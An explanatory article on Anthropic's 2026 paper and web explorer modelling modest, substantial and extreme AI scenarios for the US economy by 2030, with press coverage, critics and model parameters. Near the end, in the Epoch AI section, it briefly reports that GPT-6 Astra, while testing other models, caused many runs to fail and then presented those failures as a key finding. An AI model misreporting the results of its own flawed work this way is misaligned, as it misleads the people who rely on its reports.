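# Anthropic's September 2026 scenario of 15 percent growth and mass unemployment

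## What Anthropic published in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published an economic model of how AI could change the United States by 2030, with three scenarios. In the mildest, AI hardly shows up in the economic statistics. In the most extreme, the economy grows by 15.4 percent a year while 11.9 percent of all workers are unemployed. The headline of Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) refers to this scenario. In an ordinary boom, firms hire and unemployment falls. In the model, AI causes both the growth and the unemployment by taking over a large part of the work that professional, sales and office staff now do, which raises output and leaves many of them looking for other jobs.

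### The working paper and the explorer

The technical source is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper by Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory that sets out the equations, assumptions and results. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Jones is a growth economist whose work from the 1990s supplies the paper's account of how research produces new ideas. The paper came out under the name of the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads. The five authors state that the views are their own and not necessarily those of Anthropic or the Institute, and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

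Alongside the paper, Anthropic published an interactive web page, *What will our economic future look like?* (the explorer). It begins by describing a job as a bundle of tasks, using a nurse's day as the example. AI might help with some of the tasks, take over others and leave the rest unchanged. The page then presents the three scenarios and lets readers enter their own expectations on five points: what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do without a person, how much more productive it will make people, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job. The model uses those answers to compute the economy of 2030. Readers can also compare themselves with 10,980 American adults whom Anthropic surveyed in August 2026. Anthropic labels the page version 1.0 and expects to revise it.

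NPR covered the release on 9 September. The technology reporter Beatrice Nolan wrote about it for Fortune on 10 September, and Euronews covered it on 11 September.

### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. US GDP is currently a little over $30 trillion. The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises over a year, after adjusting for inflation.

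The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force without a job. The labor force is everyone who has work or is looking for it, so a student or pensioner who is not looking for work does not count as unemployed.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Korinek and colleagues put it at 60 percent today, a conventional round value for the United States. The other 40 percent is the capital share, which goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and computers. Estimates of the labor share vary with which incomes and parts of the economy they count. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, for example, gives a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter.

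The paper's "no-AI path" is an imagined American economy in which AI has no effect. It grows 2 percent a year, about 1.7 points from rising output per worker and 0.3 from a growing labor force, and its unemployment rate stays at 3.8 percent. Many of the paper's results are differences from this path, so they are easy to misread as changes from today. For instance, Korinek and colleagues put GDP in the extreme scenario 32 percent above the no-AI path, which makes the economy about 40 percent larger than in mid-2026 because the path itself rises in the meantime.

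The paper also divides all jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations, labeled "knowledge work" in the explorer, are management, professional, sales and office jobs, and they make up 62.4 percent of US employment. The second group is all other jobs, including construction, trucking, cooking and cleaning. In the model, AI does not directly affect the tasks in these jobs.

### The three scenarios

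In the modest scenario, AI has about the effect the internet had. By 2030 it performs around 4 percent of the tasks in the economy, half on its own and half by helping a worker. The gains arrive slowly, and Anthropic describes them as hard to see in macroeconomic data.

In the substantial scenario, AI matters more than the internet or the railroad did. It could do about half of all cognitive work by 2030, but firms and workers use it for less than half of what it could do, so it performs 12 percent of the economy's tasks. It does three quarters of those tasks without a worker. Pay in cognitive occupations stagnates relative to the no-AI path, while pay in other occupations rises.

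In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks, or roughly half of today's cognitive work. It does nine tenths of these tasks without human help and creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require very fast adoption and recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that do the research needed to build better ones.

The results for the start of 2030 are as follows.

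| Start of 2030 | No-AI path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

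The explorer gives a GDP, at 2025 prices, of $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. On every row of the table, the gap between substantial and extreme is far larger than the gap between modest and substantial.

US GDP grew 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, and growth in even the substantial scenario would exceed that. Korinek and colleagues call the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent growth unprecedented. That is true of peacetime, but official figures show US output growing faster than 15 percent a year during the mobilization of 1941 to 1943. Annual unemployment peaked slightly below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and at about 8 percent in the Covid-19 recession, although the monthly rate was briefly above 14 percent in the spring of 2020. The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment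 would last longer than that spike because the lost jobs would not come back.

The growth figures are log changes, which economists like because they can be added up over the years. Small log changes are almost the same as ordinary percentage changes, but the difference is noticeable in the extreme scenario, where a log change of 15.4 percent is an ordinary year-on-year rise of about 16.6 percent. At that rate, an economy doubles in four and a half years.

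### What the headline leaves out

The Euronews headline is accurate and includes the word "could", but it omits several details that change its meaning. The summary beneath it mentions all three scenarios and the United States, but more people will see the headline than the summary.

The model covers only the American economy, so its results don't support definite conclusions about growth or unemployment in other countries.

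"By 2030" means by January 2030, a little over three years after the paper appeared. The 15.4 percent figure is growth over the twelve months before that date, when growth is still accelerating. The 40 percent rise since mid-2026 averages slightly less than 10 percent a year. Nearly all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

The unemployment figure causes the most confusion. Euronews wrote in its summary that "nearly a fifth of office workers are out of a job", which refers to the 17.9 percent rate among cognitive workers. The rate for all workers is lower, at 11.9 percent, or about one in eight, because unemployment in other occupations falls in this scenario as employers there compete for staff. "Office workers" is also too narrow a term, since the paper's cognitive occupations include teachers, doctors, registered nurses and shop sales staff. Anthropic's own page is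 imprecise here too, giving nursing as an example of a less exposed job that a displaced programmer might take.

The summary of the French edition, Euronews' *Anthropic* (2026), turns the unemployment figure into a figure for lost jobs, with nearly a fifth of office jobs disappearing. The two measures differ because someone who loses an office job may find work as an electrician. The paper reports job losses separately. In its extreme scenario, cognitive employment is 21.5 percent lower than in mid-2026.

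NPR used a different measure and reported that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme case, with fewer than half of them finding new ones. This roughly fits the other numbers. A 21.5 percent loss in a group that holds 62.4 percent of all jobs is a little over 13 percent of all jobs. The overall unemployment rate rises by about 8 points, from 3.8 to 11.9 percent, and most of the remaining 5 points or so are people who have moved into other occupations.

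Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, overstates how much AI does in the extreme scenario. The article says that AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task and does almost all of it autonomously, which closely follows the wording on Anthropic's page. In the paper, about four fifths of cognitive work is within AI's reach by 2030, and AI performs about half. "Almost all" applies only to that half, of which AI does 90 percent without a worker. A reader of the Fortune piece could conclude that human office work has nearly ended, but in the model nearly four in five of the cognitive jobs of 2026 still exist.

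Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and NPR and Nolan both told readers that Anthropic was not predicting which one would come true. The phrase "Anthropic says" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a company forecast.

Axios gave the fullest short account of the numbers. It presented the three scenarios side by side, used the unemployment rate for all workers and said which group would bear most of the losses. It also noted that the model excludes recessions and financial turmoil, political resistance such as opposition to data centers, robots that could do physical work, and catastrophic risks from AI itself. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" and are useful for planning. Nolan pointed out that the model calculates how much the economy can produce, but not whether people who have lost their incomes would still buy it.

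### The outside readers

Economists outside Anthropic read a draft of the paper before publication and sent detailed comments. Anthropic's page thanks eighteen of them by name, including such prominent figures as Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Emi Nakamura, Pascual Restrepo and David Romer. Acemoglu and Restrepo developed much of the task-based theory of automation on which the paper's model rests. Anthropic states that it did not ask the reviewers to endorse its conclusions.

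Reviewers' comments changed the model. Several pointed out that returns on capital may rise as AI improves, which would give its owners a larger share of the gains. Several also expected wages in the occupations most affected by AI to diverge from wages elsewhere. The scenarios now include both effects. Without the second, the paper could not show cognitive workers' pay falling while other workers' pay rises.

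At least one of the eighteen, Ben Moll, openly doubts growth on this scale. The model's treatment of capital comes from his research with two co-authors. He and the economist Alex Imas wrote an essay that dismisses predictions of double-digit GDP growth within the next decade. Nolan reported on the essay in the same Fortune article that covered the three scenarios.

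## What a scenario without a probability claims

Korinek and colleagues work out in their paper what would happen to the economy if AI developed in a certain way. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) ask how likely such growth is in the next 10 to 15 years. These are different questions, so Moll could help improve the paper and still dismiss double-digit growth. An economist could accept every equation in the paper and give the extreme scenario a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance.

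### If, could and will

In the scenario, if AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, GDP grows 15.4 percent a year. This conditional claim can be correct even if AI never gets near 30 percent, so an uneventful 2030 would not by itself refute the paper. Refuting it would require AI to do everything the scenario assumes while growth or unemployment came out very differently.

Mass unemployment in the scenario also depends on assumptions about more than AI. For example, Korinek and colleagues assume that pay in cognitive occupations falls only gradually when employers need fewer people. When they rerun the extreme scenario with pay that adjusts at once, 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed instead of 17.9 percent, but pay in those occupations falls steeply.

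Korinek and colleagues write, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." Their stated purpose is to make different assumptions comparable. They also say the paper's views are their own, but this only partly separates the paper from Anthropic, which built the explorer around the same scenarios and plans to use the model in developing its policy proposals.

The Euronews headline omits the scenario's "if" and says only that the result "could" happen. That is a weak claim, because very unlikely things could happen too. Moll and Imas accept the possibility in theory, writing that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits and that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers produces a growth explosion. But they argue that for this to happen in practice, five separate assumptions would all have to hold, including fast automation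 across the whole economy and enough buyers for the output.

Korinek and colleagues write in their conclusion that "none of the three can be ruled out" today. They reason that AI has had little visible effect on the labor market so far, which fits both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one. The current data can settle little, but that is no reason to think the three scenarios equally likely.

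A forecast states how likely something is, in numbers or in words. Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, slightly below the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent. They say they are not making a forecast, but "extremely unlikely" is a judgment of probability.

Moll has also bet against growth this fast. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of the bet, made in August, on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, and Moll and one other person staked $240,000 on no. At those odds, betting on yes makes money on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and betting on no only if it is below.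 People also bet for publicity and fun, so the stakes are only a rough guide to what they believe. Unlike the paper's scenarios, though, the bet has a threshold and a deadline, and one side will lose. MacAskill's side would win if growth stayed at the extreme scenario's final rate for a full year.

Anthropic writes on its page that about 10 percent of the Americans it surveyed gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. This is the share of respondents, though it is easy to mistake for the scenario's probability.

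### Dario Amodei's statements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was combining fast growth with high unemployment long before the paper came out. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, he warned that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. That wording, including the "could", is the reporters' paraphrase. Amodei was firmer in two forecasts that Axios quoted directly. He said of the people not paying attention, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen," and of companies' shift from using AI as an assistant to having it do the job, "It's going to happen in a small amount of time."

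In the same interview he described a future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". The same combination of fast growth and high unemployment appeared in the Euronews headline 16 months later, but his version is worse than the extreme scenario, in which growth is 15 percent and unemployment is 11.9 percent. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to compare because the model doesn't distinguish junior from senior workers. The extreme scenario's loss of 21.5 percent of cognitive jobs would equal half of all entry-level cognitive jobs only if entry-level jobs made up 43 percent of cognitive employment and nobody more senior lost a job.

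At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei told the Wall Street Journal that high growth with high unemployment was "the signature of this technology", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and*. He thought growth of 5 to 10 percent together with 10 percent unemployment was possible. That growth is between the levels in the substantial and extreme scenarios, but the unemployment is close to the level in the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario, growth of 5.4 percent comes with 4.6 percent unemployment. As in 2025, Amodei paired a given amount of growth with more unemployment than his own economists' scenarios do.

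He also published a long essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported that headlines about it focused on his "prediction" that half of entry-level white-collar jobs "will be eliminated" within one to five years. In the 2025 interview, he had used "could" with the same figure. Moll and Imas recount that in February he told the New York Times that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Of his growth figures, this is the closest to the extreme scenario.

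By May 2026 Amodei's tone had changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this tenth expands to fill the working day. The idea is related to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper to use. In all three scenarios, by contrast, cognitive employment shrinks, though by only 0.5 percent in the modest one. Some of the paper's reviewers thought similarly to Amodei and questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

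A month later he was gloomier again. In a policy essay quoted by Business Today (2026), he considered a future with "significant enduring job loss" and wrote that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". That goes further than the paper by Korinek and colleagues, which stops at the start of 2030 and uses a model in which the economy eventually absorbs displaced workers. Anthropic's official position was much more cautious than its chief executive's numbers. In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), also from June, the company wrote that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

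Amodei attached no probabilities to these statements either, but the one from May 2025 has a deadline. For it to be correct, unemployment would have to reach 10 percent by May 2030, four months after the scenarios end.

"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory, one of the paper's five authors, wrote in July 2026, "at least not because of AI." Lichtenberg presents this as a sharp tension with Amodei, which seems fair as a description of the two men's moods. But McCrory's forecast runs only to the summer of 2027, and nearly all of the difference between the paper's scenarios comes after that year. His forecast could be right whichever scenario the economy is heading for.

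### Are the two ends of the range plausible?

Anthropic reports that some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was "better read as a thought experiment than a scenario". Others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show. The paper's starting values support both complaints.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of these, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. They call the 14 percent conservative, partly because the data behind it date from late 2025. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks for which people use AI rises from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, a more than twentyfold increase. In the modest scenario, it rises to 4 percent, a nearly threefold increase, and AI becomes no more useful per task than it was in 2026. Given how fast models are improving,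 assuming no further gain per task looks very cautious.

If both complaints are right, the realistic range is narrower than the published one. That doesn't make the substantial scenario the most likely outcome, although its place in the middle column of a three-column table can lead people to choose it.

The model can also produce results more extreme than the extreme scenario. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* pushed the explorer's settings as far as they would go and got an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment. Korinek and colleagues stopped well short of this. Their choice of where to stop was a judgment about what is plausible, so the scenarios reflect some view of the probabilities even though they come with no numerical estimate.

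### Catastrophe, politics and policy

Gizmodo's main complaint was that Anthropic's model of 2030 leaves out the possibility that AI kills everyone, an omission it found absurd because Anthropic researchers had publicly warned of that outcome the night before the release. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance at more than 10 percent over the next decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

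Both the paper and the explorer list catastrophic risk among their omissions. The time spans also differ, and a 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years comes to a little over 3 percent by January 2030. But there is no reason to expect an even spread, which makes Gizmodo's objection stronger than its joking tone suggests. The extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, which is also the most obvious route to the superintelligence that worries Hubinger. The danger is therefore probably greatest in the scenario with the largest economic gains, but a reader comparing the three GDP figures sees only the gains.

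The scenario also leaves out politics. Demands to pause AI development, an example Axios gives, could slow AI down well before it performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks. A recession or a financial crash could do the same.

The model also leaves out policy responses. In the extreme scenario, unemployment triples and the government doesn't change its policies. A real government would be unlikely to do that. In the spring of 2020, Congress raised and extended unemployment benefits within weeks. A forecast would therefore need to include a guess about what Congress would do. The omission is still useful for planning, because policymakers need a picture of the economy without a program before they can estimate what the program would achieve.

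### Planning without probabilities

The authors defend their approach by saying it helps people plan. McCrory told Axios that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". In their conclusion, Korinek and colleagues call preparing for potential disruption "the prudent course".

Whether preparation is prudent depends on its cost and on the odds. Suppose that a retraining system costs $10 billion to set up, and that it would save $200 billion in the extreme scenario and nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of that scenario is above 5 percent. The model can help to estimate the $200 billion, but not whether the chance is above 5 percent. Knowing the threshold still helps, because it is easier to decide whether something is more likely than 5 percent than to name its exact probability. Cheap preparations, such as collecting better data on who loses work to AI,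 are worthwhile at almost any probability.

Governments need a forecast to justify expensive measures. Clark told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public also carried, that growth on the extreme scenario's scale would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". He added, "Policymakers should get ready to spend." The first remark only describes what would follow if such growth occurred, but the second is advice, and it is good advice only if such growth is reasonably likely. A government that commits the money and then gets the modest scenario will have a large budget shortfall.

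Taxes on AI raise the same problem. McCrory discussed them with Jason Furman, a former chief economist to President Obama, at Harvard on 24 September. According to 赵's Chinese report of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, McCrory compared a tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process) to a carbon or tobacco tax, as a way to discourage excessive adoption. On growth, Furman responded that the parts of the economy AI can't automate may hold back the rest. If he is right and the extreme scenario is out of reach, a tax designed to discourage AI use would give up some of the gains from AI to prevent job losses that would not have happened anyway. The version Amodei suggested in 2025, perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model, carries less of this risk because it would raise little money if AI stayed small.

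Another way to plan without probabilities is to decide in advance what to do at each level of unemployment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does this, with separate recommendations for unemployment of roughly 5 percent, 10 percent and an unprecedented level. Unemployment ends just below 5 percent in the substantial scenario and somewhat above 10 percent in the extreme one. Congress would have to pass such a plan early, because most of the rise in unemployment in the extreme scenario comes in about two years. A government that waited for 10 percent before drafting a law would be very late.

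Unemployment is also a poor early warning, because it rises for many reasons other than AI. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The model assumes a rate for each of these, and people can start measuring them before any job losses occur.

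## How the model describes AI: tasks and five numbers

Korinek and colleagues describe the progress of AI with five numbers, all about tasks rather than jobs: how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much each use saves, how much AI does without a worker, and how many new tasks appear for people. The model computes growth, pay and unemployment from these numbers and some assumptions about investment and the job market.

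### A job as a bundle of tasks

The nurse in Anthropic's example checks on patients, draws blood, triages new arrivals, charts vital signs and orders supplies for the ward. These tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help to draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's care schedule, which economists call augmentation. It might chart the vital signs or order the supplies by itself, which is automation. It may also give the nurse work that didn't exist before, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed.

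Jobs changed in this way long before AI. Hardly any nurses write charts by hand now, and thirty years ago nobody monitored patients remotely. When a technology does a quarter of the tasks in an occupation, every worker may keep their job but do different work, or employers may need fewer people. Modeling tasks instead of listing "jobs AI can do" makes it possible to distinguish between these outcomes.

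Korinek and colleagues divide each task further into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance. They need the distinction because AI doesn't take over a task everywhere at once. One law firm may start using it for contracts this year and another next year, and the first firm may still want a partner to review the most valuable contracts without AI.

The model also weights tasks by pay, with 2024 as the base year. If employers spend twice as much on contract review as on taking minutes, contract review counts twice as much. "30 percent of the economy's tasks" therefore means tasks that account for 30 percent of all pay. Those tasks could take up more or less than 30 percent of working hours.

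### Starting values and assumptions

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of task instances AI performs (m × d) | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
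| New-task ratio (ρ) | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every 2030 value in the table is an assumption. Evidence supports the starting values, though some of it is thin.

The three scenarios start from the same values only for m and d. Korinek and colleagues keep the automation share and the new-task ratio constant within each scenario, and they start the gain per task at 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45. The scenarios therefore differ in their assumptions about what AI does today as well as how it will develop. The different starting values have little effect on the results for 2026 because AI still performs so few tasks.

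### What AI can do and how much people use it

The affected share (m) is the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, whether or not anyone uses it. The diffusion share (d) is the fraction of instances of those tasks in which people use AI. If AI can review contracts well and law firms use it for one contract in ten, the whole task counts toward m, and its d is 0.1. A better model can raise m on the day it comes out, but raising d takes purchases, training, new procedures and sometimes a regulator's approval.

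Korinek and colleagues set the starting value of m using a measure that Anthropic calls observed exposure. It scores each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude at work. The score averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations, 0.01 in all others, and 0.14 across the whole economy.

This is an odd way to measure what AI can do, because it counts only what people already do with one company's product. That lowers the figure, since a task AI could handle counts as zero if few people have tried Claude for it, even if many use a rival model. The figure is lower still because assistance to a worker counts half, although the model has a separate number for the split between assistance and automation.

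The 2030 values of m run from the low end to near the high end of ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could in principle speed up. Part of m's rise from 0.14 to 0.5 in the extreme scenario therefore comes from switching from a measure of use to a measure of feasibility. The 0.5 is also a less bold claim about capability than it looks, because Eloundou and colleagues first published their ratings in 2023, when models were far weaker than they are now.

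Korinek and colleagues choose the 2030 values separately, so a different starting value would change the path to 2030 much more than the level of GDP in 2030. The path still affects the headline figure of 15.4 percent, which is the growth rate over the final year.

Nobody counts task instances, so the starting value of d is a judgment. Korinek and colleagues begin with Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They lower that figure to 0.10 because a firm that has adopted AI uses it for only a few tasks, and only some instances of each. The reasoning is sound, but it would support 0.05 about as well.

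For 2030 they assume 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They note that people have taken up language models much faster than earlier technologies. But the figures for language models count everyone who uses AI at all, so they have the same weakness as the figures for firms. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may do only 2 percent of their work with it.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all task instances that AI performs, alone or with a worker. This share is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 (0.14 × 0.10) and reaches 30 percent in the extreme scenario (0.5 × 0.6). That is a roughly 21-fold rise, or a doubling about every nine and a half months. Most of the rise has to come from adoption, because d increases sixfold and m 3.6-fold.

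Both numbers follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. In January 2027, AI performs 1.6 percent of task instances in the modest scenario, 2.0 percent in the substantial one and 2.6 percent in the extreme one. No existing survey could reliably detect differences that small. A year later the shares are 2.2, 3.9 and 7.5 percent, which are much easier to tell apart. In the extreme scenario, the share rises from 17 to 30 percent during 2029.

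A sixfold rise in d by 2030 is hard to reconcile with the argument of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. In the model's terms, m rises and d lags behind. They want to remove such bottlenecks and don't think they are permanent, so their argument casts doubt on a d of 0.6 in January 2030 but doesn't rule it out later.

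Capability and adoption rise together in all three scenarios, so none of them describes an economy with very capable AI that few people use. Combining the extreme scenario's m of 0.5 with the modest scenario's d of 0.2 gives 10 percent, slightly less than in the substantial scenario. Only the product of m and d affects the results, so very capable AI that few people use can have the same effect as weaker AI that people use constantly, as long as the other three numbers are equal.

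Korinek and colleagues write that AI acts like a "normal technology" in the modest scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), also uses the phrase, but it includes electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Electricity had enormous economic effects, so the modest scenario isn't a reliable summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

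### The gain per task

The gain per task (a) is how much the cost of a task instance falls, in logarithms, when AI performs it or helps with it. The same spending produces 35 percent more at a gain of 0.30, 57 percent more at 0.45, and about 2.2 times as much at 0.80.

The starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 reflect field trials and studies of firms that are unusually advanced in their use of AI. One of those firms is Anthropic, whose staff are not typical office workers. But Korinek and colleagues could have chosen a much higher figure. Another Anthropic study estimated a gain of 1.6 from people's conversations with Claude, which means that a task takes about a fifth of the usual time. Korinek and colleagues use roughly a quarter of the 1.6 figure. A lower value makes sense, because a conversation doesn't show how long the worker later spends checking and correcting the answer.

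In the extreme scenario, the gain rises by 0.10 a year to 0.80 in 2030, which is only half the estimate from conversations. This is probably the easiest of the scenario's five assumptions to believe.

Korinek and colleagues apply the same gain whether AI helps a worker or does the task alone. So even in the extreme scenario, a contract review that AI does alone costs about 45 percent of what a human review would have cost without AI, before any change in the price of capital. That seems expensive for something that consists mostly of computing time, so the saving on automated tasks could turn out to be much larger than in the model.

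### With a worker or without one

The automation share (ψ) is the fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does alone. In the model, it doesn't affect the cost saving, but it determines who gets paid. When a lawyer reviews a contract with AI's help, the pay still goes to a worker. When AI reviews it alone, the whole payment goes to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper. Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines which case applies, so a firm in the model can't keep the lawyer on an automated task and still get the saving.

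The evidence for ψ comes from Anthropic's classification of how people use Claude. About half of the use on its chat site looks like automation, where the user hands over a task and Claude carries it out, as does about three quarters of the use where customers connect Claude to their own software. These shares match the values of ψ in the modest and substantial scenarios. The extreme scenario uses 0.9 to represent a world where people normally hand work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

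A worker can hand a task to AI without being replaced. An analyst who asks Claude for a market report, finds two errors in it and rewrites the ending has delegated the task, but the employer still pays the analyst to produce the report. Nobody can tell from usage records how often this happens.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested the question more directly by giving leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standard for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 percent would mean AI could take over the task. The best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing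 so little room to respond that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of both leaders. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Work that a person has to check and repair counts as augmentation in the model, so by this evidence ψ is currently close to zero for research work at Epoch. It is surely higher for customer service or bookkeeping, where more of the work is routine. Tasks can also move quickly from augmentation to automation. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

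A ψ of 0.9 is hard to justify because it has to hold while AI performs about half of today's cognitive work. By then AI would have moved far beyond charts and routine emails into open-ended work, which it currently does worst. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and its results on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the gap persists, ψ will fall as AI spreads into harder work. The extreme scenario makes sense only if the gap has mostly closed by 2030.

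### Tasks lost and tasks created

The new-task ratio (ρ) is the amount of new human work for each unit of work that AI automates. If ρ is 0.5, one new task appears for every two that AI automates. The net loss of human tasks is (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d.

In the modest scenario, AI performs 4 percent of task instances and automates half of them, or 2 percent of the economy's tasks. New tasks make up for half of that, so the net loss is 1 percent. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent, new tasks make up for a quarter of that, and the net loss is a little under 7 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent and no new tasks appear. AI performs two and a half times as many tasks in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, but the net loss of human tasks is four times as large.

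The historical evidence comes from a 2019 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which split past changes in the demand for labor into the effects of automation and of new tasks. Korinek and colleagues read it as showing that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, a ratio of about 1, but grew at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario uses the later ratio, which was worse for workers, and no scenario uses the earlier one.

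A ratio of zero has no precedent in those seventy years. It could still hold in the scenario, because new kinds of work take time to develop and the scenario lasts only three and a half years. AI might also do the new tasks itself, which a power loom or a spreadsheet could not. But zero is a very strict assumption. The nurse on Anthropic's page gets new work from AI, such as checking how well it triages patients. If AI performed half of today's cognitive work, someone would probably have to check and answer for at least part of it. With a ratio of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the extreme scenario's net loss would be 13.5 percent of tasks instead of 27.

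The two milder scenarios make assumptions about new tasks that favor workers. New tasks appear in step with automation, all in cognitive occupations, and employers fill them immediately. In practice, inventing a new role and training people for it takes time.

The new-task ratio will also be hard to measure in real time. Korinek and colleagues say people can potentially measure every number behind the explorer. They mention what AI can do, how many firms use it, how much it saves and how long displaced workers search for jobs. They don't mention new tasks, which often have no name or category in official statistics until they are common.

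### Robots and the limit on m

The model has no robots that could take over physical work. AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations, so m can't exceed those occupations' share of employment, 0.624, however capable AI becomes.

The limit is rough because it is supposed to be a share of pay, but Korinek and colleagues use a share of employment. They do this because everyone in the model earns the same wage before AI arrives. In reality, managers and professionals earn more on average than cooks and cleaners, so the true share of pay is higher.

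The boundary also runs between occupations rather than tasks. Registered nurses are in the cognitive group, so bathing a patient counts as work that AI will eventually be able to affect, even though Anthropic itself uses it as an example of something AI can't do. A truck driver's paperwork, however, counts as permanently beyond AI's reach. Korinek and colleagues partly correct for this when they convert their survey's answers into values of m. They go no higher than 95 percent of knowledge work, to allow for tasks that people will continue to do in person.

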